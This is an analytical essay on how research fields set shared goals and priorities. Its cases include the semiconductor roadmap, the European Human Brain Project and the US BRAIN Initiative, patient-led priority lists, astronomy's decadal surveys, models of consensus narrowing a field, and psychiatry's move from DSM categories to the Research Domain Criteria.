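The shorter interval explains only a modest part of the fall in microprocessor prices. Flamm attributes roughly half of the fall in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing and the rest mainly to better chip designs. Moving to two-year generations accounts for perhaps a sixth to a third of the manufacturing half, or between 8% and 17% of the total. Flamm considers this kind of estimate too low because it leaves out the greater speed of smaller transistors. The roadmap can't have contributed more than the shorter interval did, and companies had other reasons to hurry.

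The order of events suggests that competition set the pace. The 1994 roadmap still scheduled a new generation every three years. The 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early, and the roadmap did not move to two-year intervals until 1997. According to Kyu, leading microprocessors reached 180 nanometres in October 1999, about two years ahead of the 1994 schedule, and 130 nanometres in July 2001, about three years ahead. Gargini, who worked at Intel at the time, says the company decided in 1989, before there was any roadmap, to introduce new manufacturing technology every two years because it was four years behind its Japanese rivals. Khan also attributes the acceleration to the race for the fastest personal computer chip, and found that the early roadmaps almost perfectly extended the existing trend.

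Later events are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the roadmap set the pace. Later editions kept forecasting a return to three-year generations, and some people in the industry openly wanted one because slower generations would have been more profitable. Flamm reports that companies kept to two-year generations anyway. A company that slowed down while its rivals did not could lose badly, whatever the roadmap forecast.

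Prices of power transistors and rectifiers, which handle electrical power and don't depend on having the smallest features, also fell much faster after 1995, by 10% to 13% a year compared with less than 1% a year before. Flamm takes the breadth of the change as a sign that faster innovation spread widely. But the roadmap was about mainstream silicon chips, so something else, perhaps tougher competition, probably lowered prices across the industry. If so, some of the fall in memory and processor prices must have had the same cause.

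Flamm acknowledges competition, but he argues that SEMATECH adopted the two-year interval as a goal when it reorganised in 1992, and that the roadmap was crucial to achieving it because so many separate suppliers had to improve at once. He had helped devise the government policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he isn't disinterested. His argument seems plausible even though the roadmap's dates were wrong. A coating maker's preparations for 180 nanometres were useful whether that generation came in 2001 or 1999. Everybody agreed on the order of the generations and on what each would need, so when the leading chip makers sped up, their suppliers could speed up together.

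The case for the roadmap is stronger for problems ten or more years away, which competition handles badly. According to Gargini, Gordon Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry would do about the thinning insulator, but nobody was willing to act until the international roadmap began in 1998. Even then SEMATECH declined to build prototypes of the solution, though Gargini says it was persuaded to pay IMEC $12 million to build them. Gargini chaired the roadmap and so had a stake in its success, and companies might have found the same materials a little later without the roadmap. Kyu, who had no such stake, concluded that it is still difficult to show that the roadmaps caused the industry's progress.

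Even a small benefit to the industry would have justified making the roadmap. Spencer and Seidel put its cost at about $1 million a year, and they expected the industry's sales to exceed $135 billion in 1995.

### Why the shared roadmap ended

The roadmap began to lose its usefulness when feature size stopped predicting everything else. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, so smaller transistors packed more heat into the same area. The 2003 edition forecast that processor clock speeds would rise from about 3 gigahertz to 53 by 2018. Processors reached their power limit almost at once, and Gargini puts the ceiling since then at 5 or 6 gigahertz. New materials and shapes helped transistors keep shrinking, but feature size was now a much poorer guide to a computer's speed.

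Companies also stopped using a shared measure and began to define a generation in ways that flattered their own products. By 2023 the industry was selling "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" technologies and discussing 2-nanometre ones, but the most advanced chips were at about 12 nanometres by the 1994 definition. If two companies both announced a 3-nanometre process, a buyer could not conclude that their transistors were the same size.

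Meanwhile the number of companies making the most advanced chips in their own factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, according to figures Khan cites. A public document is a good way for thirty chip makers to tell hundreds of suppliers what they need, but a handful can talk to the suppliers directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each bought a stake in ASML, the leading developer of the next kind of lithography machine, to concentrate their research there. The remaining companies were also each other's fiercest rivals. In Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date*, the analyst Dan Hutcheson compared the industry to a football season, which starts out fun but gets rough by the playoffs. Semiconductor Digest reported that every leading company now had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with the others.

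SEMATECH and the industry's main body for funding university research stopped supporting the roadmap after the 2013 edition. The last edition, dated 2015, came out in July 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported its forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer make economic sense by 2021. According to HPCwire, the roadmap nonetheless maintained that Moore's law would continue for some time, since manufacturers could still fit more into a chip by stacking transistors.

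Slower shrinking made the roadmap's forecast harder to write, and having fewer companies left fewer people who needed to read it. Either change alone would have damaged the roadmap, but many people still wanted one. The engineering society IEEE took over in 2016 with a successor that also covers whole computer systems. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2024) describes another, which hundreds of American experts produced in 2023 because they felt the lack of unified guidance. Manufacturers now often build a system by combining several separately made chips, and no single number describes progress for such systems as feature size once did for a chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Heterogeneous Integration Through Industry Roadmap Improvements*, a team led by Intel argued in March 2026 that roadmaps had not kept up with this approach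 and that the resulting gaps in coordination could hold the industry back.

### Stable goals, stable measures and known routes

For about a decade, chip makers following the semiconductor roadmap had a fixed goal and a fixed measure of progress, but they did not know how they would reach the goal beyond the next couple of chip generations. People sometimes explain the roadmap's success by saying that chip makers knew where they were going, but this explanation does not separate the goal, the measure and the method.

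Engineers can plan towards a target before anyone knows how to reach it, as they did with the area of a memory cell, the part of a chip that stores one bit. In 2001 the roadmap set a target of 0.0041 square micrometres by 2013, and nobody knew how to make a cell that small. Over the next twelve years, later editions raised the 2013 figure to 0.0061, cut it to 0.0031 and finally set it at 0.0047. Kyu reports that engineers knew of a solution by 2007 and had only mass production left to perfect by 2013. Because every edition gave the area in square micrometres, everyone could see how far the target had moved and in which direction.

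Two American programmes in biology differed in the same respects:

| Programme | Was the goal stable? | Was the measure stable? | Was the route known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor roadmap, 1992 to about 2003 | Yes: more transistors at lower cost | Yes: feature size | Only for the next two generations or so |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003 | Yes: the sequence of human DNA | Yes: letters read to an agreed accuracy | In outline, but the methods were too slow and expensive |
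| US campaign against cancer, from 1971 | In name only | Deaths, which gave laboratories little guidance | No |

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its planners allowed fifteen years and about $3 billion, and spent much of the early years on maps of the genome and better sequencing methods. Their plan changed, especially after a private company announced in 1998 that it would finish sooner with a different method. The project's leaders could respond by bringing their dates forward because they knew how many letters were left and had agreed how few errors they would accept. They declared the work complete in 2003, two years early. They still had to decide what "complete" meant, and about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that their methods could not read, stayed unfinished until 2022.

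President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976. But cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes and effective treatments, so the single goal became many as researchers learned more. The national cancer death rate was easy enough to measure, but a laboratory could not have used it to work out what to have ready by 1980, as a coating maker could with a feature size. Adjusted for age, the rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier and treatments have improved.

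Another common measure, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, can change in meaning while people are using it. Someone who will die of cancer at seventy does not count as a survivor if doctors find the cancer at sixty-seven, but does if a new scan finds it at sixty-three. As scans improve, the survival rate can therefore rise without anybody living longer.

Doctors treating the most common childhood leukaemia had a better target within the larger one. The disease develops fast and doctors nearly always find it within weeks, so five-year survival measures much the same thing from one decade to the next. In the 1960s, about one child in ten survived that long. Nobody knew which drugs would work together, but doctors could compare combinations in successive trials and keep whichever saved more children. Today about nine in ten survive.

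## Winning the agreement of those who must do the work

Chip makers wrote the semiconductor roadmap with their suppliers, and the same companies then built and bought the machines. People who write problem lists usually have no such influence over their readers, who can admire a list without changing what they work on.

Authors can seek three levels of agreement. Consultation means asking people what they think. Endorsement means that they, or somebody entitled to speak for them, approve the result. Commitment means that somebody promises money, staff or working time. Each level is harder to get than the one before, so the names on a jointly written list, such as the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, don't show how much anyone has promised to do.

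Two large brain-research programmes began within months of each other in 2013. The European programme's leaders won the promise of a billion euros while many neuroscientists still doubted the plan, whereas the American programme's organisers spent a year asking neuroscientists what the plan should be.

### Europe's plan to simulate a brain

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised that within ten years he would simulate the human brain on a supercomputer, including all 86 billion nerve cells and the 100 trillion connections between them. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, Markram suggested that the model might be conscious, and that it would help researchers design drugs and replace some animal experiments. At the time he was running a project in Lausanne, Switzerland, to simulate a small column of rat brain.

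The formal proposal for the Human Brain Project was more cautious. Its aim, as quoted by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, was to build shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Neuroscientists could count the cells in a simulation, but they had no agreed test of whether it worked as a brain does.

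The European Commission chose the project through a contest for ten-year "flagship" programmes worth €1 billion each. It had designed the contest partly to help European industry catch up in computing. In January 2013, a jury of 25 picked two winners from six finalists. The jury included at least one neuroscientist, along with people from other fields. The Commission never published the jurors' names, saying that secrecy protected them from repercussions.

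One criterion for selecting the Human Brain Project was the size of the scientific community involved, and more than 240 laboratories were expected to take part. But in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained that they and others had joined despite disagreeing with parts of the proposal and with some of the promises used to sell it. They thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again, and trusted that scientists would work out the details together. Fewer neuroscientists therefore endorsed the plan than the number of participating laboratories suggested.

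The project's leaders needed money as well as endorsement, because the Commission was going to pay only about half of the billion euros. Scientists across Europe would have to raise most of the rest from national agencies and other funders, and then apply to the project's managers to join.

### The revolt of 2014

In spring 2014 the Human Brain Project's executive board announced that it would drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. The 18 scientists leading that work resigned. On 7 July neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach too narrow, questioned how it was run, and asked for a transparent review of both the science and the management. They pledged that if the Commission refused, they would not apply for the partnering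 projects that were supposed to bring in half the budget. About 150 people signed at first, and the number soon passed 800.

Frégnac and Laurent objected on scientific grounds that researchers lacked a detailed map of the connections between nerve cells to base a large simulation on, and that nobody had stated which biological hypotheses the simulation would test. Other critics compared the plan to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom in the hope of understanding its software. The project's supporters replied that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its difficulties were mostly technological.

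The project's board agreed to mediation that September. A committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project reported in March 2015, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board of directors, and with it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. Several board members' own projects had benefited from the board's decisions. Markram also sat on all the boards meant to advise him. The mediators wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result.

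Their scientific recommendations mostly aimed to make the project smaller and more definite. They wanted concrete objectives that researchers could reach in the time available, fewer priorities, the return of cognitive neuroscience, and open competitions for outside teams. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that they also wanted the simulation broken into smaller, better-defined computing problems.

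### What the project delivered

A larger board replaced the three-person executive committee, Markram lost his place in the leadership, and research groups had to compete for funding again in each phase. By the time the project ended in 2023, its researchers had made a three-dimensional atlas with maps of more than 200 brain areas. They had also built EBRAINS, an online platform where other scientists can find brain data and run models, and given outside users access to two experimental computers with brain-like circuits. In a trial with 356 people, one team was testing whether a computer model of a patient's brain could help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start.

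Nobody simulated a whole human brain. Frégnac, who had stayed in the project, said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, an outside neuroscientist who had signed the open letter, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, were much more favourable and called the results impressive, but they also wrote that the early quarrels still partly divided the field.

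Those quarrels may have cost the project funding. According to the final accounts, it received €607 million. The EU paid €406 million of that, close to what the Commission had planned, but other sources contributed about €200 million, well under half of what the plan required from them. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had already noticed national agencies' reluctance to become partners. Some agencies may have been short of money, but few had a good reason to pay for a project that so many of their own neuroscientists were boycotting.

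### How the BRAIN Initiative began

President Obama announced the American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, in April 2013. Many American neuroscientists shared their European colleagues' worries that the goals were vague and that the programme would take money from other research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, responded by asking a working group of 15 brain scientists to decide what the initiative should do.

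NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014) reports that its working group held four workshops with invited experts in the summer of 2013, each with time for public comment, and published a preliminary report in September. The group then sought criticism from the leaders and members of the Society for Neuroscience, the largest professional body in the field, and from the presidents of the societies for doctors who treat brain disorders. The final report came out in June 2014.

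The group recommended concentrating on circuits of interacting nerve cells and spending the first five years mainly on better tools. It set seven priorities: identifying the types of brain cell, mapping their connections, recording their activity, changing that activity to see what it causes, developing theory, studying human brains directly, and combining all of these to explain thought and behaviour. Many teams could then compete for grants to pursue the same priority in different ways.

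Broad priorities like these are easier to agree on than a single simulation, partly because they rule out so little. A neuroscientist who disliked one method of recording nerve cells could support the third priority and propose another method. But nobody can say exactly when researchers have met such a priority. The initiative's latest road map, from November 2025, seems even broader. According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, it was based on a survey of about a hundred people who work for the initiative, and outside researchers later commented on the results. The neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon found the road map reasonable but vague about how to reach its goals: "It doesn't give you something to argue with."

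Agreement among scientists did not secure the funding either. The working group asked for $4.5 billion over ten years from fiscal year 2016, and NIH (2014) announced that its director had accepted the recommendations the day he received them. R&D World reported that NIH had by then put up $40 million for 2014 and the president had requested $100 million for 2015. Congress later raised the annual budget, which reached $680 million by 2023 but fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025. The director could endorse the plan, but Congress committed the money one year at a time and could withdraw it even if no one had changed their mind about the science.

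### The ten-year assessment

*The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, by Bader, Bingham and colleagues on the NIH staff, assesses the initiative's grants for studying brain circuits in its first ten years. These came to about $1 billion between 2014 and 2023. The programme's most distinctive experiment was to fund large teams that combined different methods and species. Papers from the five-year team grants had a median citation score of 2.6, compared with 1.1 for papers from ordinary NIH grants in similar areas. A score of 1.0 is typical for papers of the same year and topic. Of the first 17 team projects, which had three-year grants, 59% later won one of the larger five-year grants in open competition.

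These are good results, but citations show how much attention other scientists paid to the work and are weak evidence that anyone understands the brain better. Large, well-funded teams may attract citations because they include well-known scientists. Bader and colleagues were also judging their own programme, and they did not try to measure what the year of consultation had contributed.

### What the two programmes can and cannot show

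It is tempting to conclude that the American programme did better because its organisers asked first. The two programmes differed in too many other ways for that, as did the Graphene Flagship, the other winner of the European contest, which funds work on a very thin form of carbon:

| | Human Brain Project | Graphene Flagship | BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Simulate the brain and build computing tools | Turn a known material into products | Develop tools for studying brain circuits |
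| Who chose it | A secret jury | The same jury | The president, with a scientific working group setting priorities |
| Money | About half from the EU, the rest from partners | The same arrangement | Annual federal budgets |
| Who ran it at first | Three scientists, with their own projects in it | A board including the leaders of all its parts | Government agencies, through reviewed grants |

A programme to build better microscopes and electrodes can succeed in part, since each new tool is useful by itself, but one to simulate a whole brain is much more likely to fail. So the American programme might have gone smoothly without any workshops, and the European one might have disappointed people even if every neuroscientist had agreed to it.

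The secret jury seems less important as a cause of the controversy when the graphene project is considered, because that project won the same contest under the same rules and caused little controversy. Its leaders shared control more widely, but they also had an engineering goal that did not depend on filling large gaps in basic knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

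The records of the dispute are more informative than the outcomes because the people who withdrew explained why. Some laboratories refused to join at the start because they thought the approach was too narrow. Others joined despite their doubts and revolted when the board removed their part of the work. Consultation in 2012 would probably have revealed the first group's objections, but it would not have protected the second group, who needed a say in how the project was run because the board could rewrite the plan two years later.

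### What happened after patients published their Top 10s

The James Lind Alliance's partnerships offer more cases, and they differ less from one another than the brain programmes do, because they all follow much the same procedure. Staley and colleagues asked interviewees what happened once a partnership had agreed on its ten priorities.

Priorities seemed more likely to lead to funded studies when partners had committed to act after the list came out. One interviewee had led partnerships on two skin conditions. The Eczema Society supported the one on eczema, but the one on cellulitis, a skin infection, had no such organisation and too few people willing to keep promoting its priorities. Many partnerships had run out of money and energy by the time they published their lists, just when they needed to start persuading funders.

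Inviting funders to meetings did little to sway them. Working with them afterwards, for instance on a joint call for proposals, helped more. Parkinson's UK did this with Marie Curie, a charity for people with terminal illnesses, and other charities whose lists also included a question about incontinence.

Somebody also had to turn broad topics into research questions, and these could be poor if the people who made the list weren't involved. One funder wrote a call for proposals without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that no research team could write a proposal. A partnership on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect the results of treatment, but funders took this as a question about parents who are mentally ill themselves, which other researchers were already studying. Parents of disabled children had more success with a call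 on managing incontinence. The funder had asked for a survey of what the health service was doing, and the parents pointed out that this would miss what families did for themselves. The research team added families' own practices to its proposal and won the grant, and two of the parents joined the study as investigators.

The interviewees knew of no researcher who had changed plans in order to work on a Top 10 priority, or who had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers mostly cited the lists to strengthen applications for studies they already wanted to do.

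The study has limits. Its twenty interviewees were recalling events that had sometimes happened years before, and the two interviewers had long experience of supporting such partnerships. A strong charity may also attract researchers to a disease whether or not it sponsors a list.

### The chronic Lyme disease partnership

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Some patients report pain and exhaustion long after treatment, and doctors and patients disagree about what causes these symptoms and how to treat them. A patient organisation, Lyme Disease Action, led a partnership to set research priorities for chronic Lyme disease. It wanted clinical researchers on the steering group but could not recruit any. The organisation's lead told Staley and colleagues that some of these researchers seemed to feel the partnership "shouldn't even be happening".

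The partnership went ahead without them and produced its priorities. Seven years later, UK researchers had still not taken up any of the priorities, though people in some other countries had shown interest.

Better publicity would probably not have helped, because the researchers objected to an assumption underlying the list. Asking how to treat chronic Lyme disease assumes that Lyme disease causes patients' lasting symptoms, which a doctor may doubt. Patients and doctors might have been able to agree on a study of what causes the symptoms, since either side could have expected the evidence to support it. But someone would first have had to negotiate that question with the researchers, who were unwilling to take part.

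### How astronomers tie their ranking to a budget

Ranking is more closely linked to money in American astronomy than in most fields. About once a decade since the 1960s, a committee of the US National Academies has gathered proposals from across the field and ranked the large telescopes and space missions astronomers want most. NASA and the other federal agencies that pay for big telescopes also pay for these decadal surveys, and they tell the committee roughly what budgets to expect. The 2001 survey ranked what became the James Webb Space Telescope first among large projects, and NASA launched it twenty years later.

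The survey is still only an endorsement, and Congress decides whether to fund the projects. But the agencies have good reason to follow the ranking, because they asked for it and can use it to defend their budget requests. Astronomers also have good reason to accept it, even when their own project loses, because no university can build a space telescope alone and a divided field might get none. The committee also has to consider costs. The 2001 survey estimated that the Webb telescope would cost about $1 billion, but it cost about $10 billion. Since the 2010 survey, committees have used independent cost estimates.

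A neuroscientist with a laboratory and a grant can ignore a ranking much more easily. The astronomers' method probably works best where researchers share a few expensive instruments and a few agencies pay for them.

### Does consensus favour established researchers?

If a list needs the agreement of people already working in the field, it may end up favoring the work they already do. An experiment supports part of this worry. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to reviewers at a leading medical school, and the reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

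The brain programmes also give some support to it. Several members of the American working group had helped invent the kinds of tool that the group recommended developing further. Karl Deisseroth, for example, was a pioneer of optogenetics, a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light, which is among the methods named under the fourth priority. The group's members may well have been right about the tools, since the people who invented a technique often know it best. In Europe, the signatories of the open letter wanted the Human Brain Project's money to go to grants for individual scientists if the review failed, and many of them could have expected to apply for those grants.

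Markram dismissed his critics as unwilling to accept a "paradigm shift". They had good reasons for their doubts, and the simulation never appeared. But one failure is poor evidence against funding unlikely projects. A funder that backs ten of them may be glad if one works, and a committee that needs broad agreement might have turned down all ten.

A field can agree on priorities and still leave room for risk if it doesn't have to agree on each project. The neurobiologist Moriel Zelikowsky told The Transmitter that the BRAIN Initiative had let scientists ask riskier questions that did not fit anywhere else at NIH. A working group of established scientists had set its priorities, but they had chosen aims that teams could pursue in ways the group had not thought of. Reviewers still chose among the proposals, so some of the bias that Boudreau and colleagues found probably remained.

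The Lyme case is harder to answer because established researchers could stop the work in Britain simply by staying away, without having to argue for safer choices. Authors in that position need the agreement of somebody who can do the research, who may not be a leading figure in the field or even in the same country. When one charity for people with multiple sclerosis wanted a clinical trial, it helped research groups plan one, and an American charity paid for it.

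## How a shared list can narrow a field

A problem list is supposed to direct researchers to the questions on it, so it may draw them away from others. The James Lind Alliance's Top 10 lists can't have done much harm of this kind, since they seem to have changed few researchers' plans. Other public signals about what matters influence researchers more, and studies have measured the influence of one of them, the scientific prize.

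### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if a prizewinner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They compared each one with five topics in the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown at much the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize.

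Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and attracting 37% more new researchers. Nearly half of these newcomers were at the start of their careers, when people often choose the subject they will work on for decades. Extra grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth, since NIH funding for the 2,853 prizewinning topics that received it was about the same before and after the prize.

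Some scholars had expected the opposite, because a prize might suggest that the best work on a topic is already done. Winners do tend to move on to other topics. Still, the comparison can't prove that prizes cause growth, because a prize committee may notice that a topic is about to grow quickly before paper counts show it. Jin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that prizes cause growth.

A topic can also grow without making progress, since researchers can publish 40% more papers by repeating an experiment with small variations. The newcomers to the prizewinning topic would otherwise have worked on something else, and the study did not estimate what other topics lost. But it found no sign that crowded topics become uniform. The topics that grew most drew people from a wider range of earlier subjects than the topics they were matched with.

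Prizes are only a partial proxy for lists, because most prizes reward finished work. Other researchers learn from a prize that somebody has found a method that works, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. A list of open questions doesn't provide that evidence, so it probably attracts researchers less strongly unless money or jobs come with it.

### Zollman's model and the ulcer example

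Crowding does the most damage when everyone has abandoned the better option. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations in 2007 and 2010 to study how this could happen even when each researcher reasons well. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new drug is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. In every round, each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, counts the successes, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. The doctors can learn more about the new drug only if someone prescribes it, so if a run of bad luck persuades them all to give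 it up, they stop collecting evidence that could change their minds.

Zollman compared groups of doctors who all see each other's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a ring, an unlucky batch of results reaches only a few doctors at first, so the others may keep prescribing the new drug long enough to discover that it is better.

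Zollman's real-life example was the peptic ulcer. Doctors in the early twentieth century debated whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reports that an influential 1954 study by Palmer convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Palmer had looked for bacteria in about a thousand patients, but with a method that could not detect the kind that causes ulcers. Researchers settled on acid, and the authorities fined a Greek doctor for treating ulcers with antibiotics. The acid explanation prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported the bacterium in 1983.

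Critics of this account point out that nobody has properly shown the bacterial theory was popular before 1954. If few researchers were pursuing it, Palmer can't have driven many away. The example still illustrates what a false consensus could look like, but it is weak evidence that fast communication caused this one.

### A worked illustration

A simpler calculation shows why separate judgements can protect a good idea. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and researchers drop the new one if it succeeds in fewer than half of 10 trials. If the field relies on one shared test, it will drop the better method about 17% of the time. If three groups each run their own test and act only on their own result, all three will drop it about 0.5% of the time (0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17).

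Most of the protection against dropping the better method comes from the three groups deciding separately, rather than from the larger number of trials. If they pooled their 30 trials and made one decision by the same rule, they would still drop the better method about 10% of the time.

Separate decisions have a cost, which appears when the new method is worse than the old one and works only 40% of the time:

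| How researchers decide | Everyone drops a method that works 60% of the time | Someone keeps a method that works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One shared test of 10 trials | 17% | 37% |
| Three groups pool 30 trials | 10% | 18% |
| Three groups each act on their own 10 trials | 0.5% | 75% |

Three groups working independently almost never all abandon a good method, but in three out of four cases at least one of them keeps using a bad one.

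Zollman's model and this illustration are about shared results, so applying them to problem lists, which share questions, is an inference. It seems reasonable where many groups accept the list-makers' opinion of what is worth trying in place of their own, because an approach that the list-makers wrongly leave out may then never be tried. It seems less reasonable for a long, unranked list, like the hundred questions in conservation physiology, which could just as easily spread researchers across different problems.

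### When more variety helps

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many different settings, at least 10,000 times each. They found that seeing fewer colleagues' results helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. In Zollman's simulations, the better option worked 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, and a researcher would need about a million trials to tell them apart reliably. The worked illustration is similarly sensitive, since with 100 trials instead of 10, a single shared test would drop the better method less than 2% of the time.

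A young field may well be in the difficult range, since it tends to have few researchers and little data. Other models also suggest that variety helps with difficult problems. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) compared six families of models, including some in which teams search many possible designs for the best one. Across these models, groups that kept several options open for longer reached better answers, though more slowly. The main exceptions were problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and teams whose members had conflicting incentives.

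But in all these models, the problem is well specified and everyone agrees on how good a given solution is. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field often don't agree on that, so the models fit such a field poorly even if it has few researchers and little data. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Wu and O’Connor describe one in which teams of six built technologies step by step. Teams whose members saw all of one another's innovations failed to find the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. In another experiment, less connected groups generally did worse.

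Wu and O'Connor also warn that too much variety wastes effort on poor theories and delays agreement on good ones. If the poor theory is about a medical treatment, the delay harms patients. Zollman similarly wrote, in a passage quoted on the reference page *transient diversity*, that a group can preserve variety by keeping information from researchers or by giving them extreme starting beliefs, but that doing both makes the variety "too stable" and leaves the group worse off than doing either alone.

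Wu and O'Connor reject several measures such as asking scientists to hide their results or be stubborn for the good of the field, which they consider impractical or unethical. They see more promise in having funders coordinate who works on what, so that somebody is paid to test the less popular options. A funder could use a problem list for this, as long as it doesn't fund only the items at the top.

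### How diagnoses became a condition for grants

Psychiatry is a better-documented case of narrowing than ulcer research, although the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the central document in this case, was not written as a problem list. The third edition, published in 1980, defined each disorder by a checklist of symptoms so that psychiatrists who saw the same patient would be more likely to agree on a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's international classification lists largely the same disorders.

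Psychiatrists can apply a checklist consistently even if the patients who meet it don't all have the same illness. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients can both qualify with only one symptom in common, and one may sleep too much while the other sleeps too little.

Michael First, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, recalled in a commentary in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012) that in 1980 many people expected researchers to eventually find the biology behind each diagnostic category, so that psychiatrists could diagnose disorders with laboratory tests, as other doctors do. After thirty years of intensive work, he wrote, researchers had found no gene or biological marker useful for psychiatric diagnosis. First thought this was mostly because mental illness was much more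 complicated than people had expected, but he thought the categories had probably contributed too.

By then scientists used the categories for much more than communicating with one another. In *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, Cuthbert and Insel (2013) reported that DSM and international diagnoses had become the standard for getting research grants, running drug trials and winning approval for new drugs. In *Evolving Concepts of the Schizophrenia Spectrum*, Cuthbert and Morris (2021) describe a "de facto requirement" in grant review that hypotheses address the official categories, which they say defeated applications proposing anything else.

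Reviewers preferred the official categories for understandable reasons. If two laboratories both study schizophrenia as the manual defines it, others can compare their results, whereas researchers who study "patients with poor working memory" must first persuade reviewers that the group is meaningful. But this preference made it hard to find out whether the categories were valid. A researcher who compares people with schizophrenia only to healthy people may find a difference in the brain, but can't tell whether people with bipolar disorder share it.

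Later studies that ignored the boundaries suggest that this was a real loss. One American research network recruited patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, and schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both. It sorted them by cognitive tests and electrical responses in the brain, and found three groups that cut across the diagnoses. The groups also differed on brain scans, which had not been used to sort them. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28% of the patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on the cognitive measures, although psychiatrists often regard severe cognitive impairment as typical of the illness. Among those with psychotic bipolar disorder, usually considered a disorder of mood, 46% had moderate or severe cognitive impairment.

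The claim about grant review is harder to check. Cuthbert, Insel and Morris all worked at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) when they made the claim, so they knew the review process well. But they were also defending the institute's replacement for the old categories. They didn't say how many applications failed for this reason, and outsiders can't count them because NIMH's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, publishes data only on the grants it funds.

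### The Research Domain Criteria

NIMH began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project in 2009. Its staff wanted scientists to start from basic functions such as memory, fear and the response to reward, and then study how each goes wrong. A function can vary by degrees from normal to abnormal and can be disturbed in several disorders. RDoC was meant only for research, and psychiatrists still use the official diagnoses with their patients.

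Staff at the institute chose five broad domains, including cognition and social processes. They then held a workshop on each domain, where 30 to 40 experts decided which functions belonged in it. To include a function, the experts had to find strong evidence both that it was a real feature of behaviour and that it corresponded to a specific biological system, such as a brain circuit. They left out several candidates that failed one test or the other. The results went into a table called the matrix, with functions in the rows and ways of studying them, from genes to patients' own reports, in the columns.

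Cuthbert and Morris explain that the institute needed such examples partly to give applicants and reviewers a standard for judging grants, just as established criteria had helped the DSM dominate grant review. The institute did not limit applicants to the functions in the matrix, and it kept accepting studies of ordinary diagnoses.

In one study that illustrates this approach, researchers asked patients with various anxiety disorders to imagine the scenes they feared, then ranked the patients by how strongly their bodies reacted. Surprisingly, the patients with the strongest reactions coped best in daily life, and those with the weakest were the most impaired. Researchers comparing patients who shared one diagnosis with healthy people could easily have missed this pattern.

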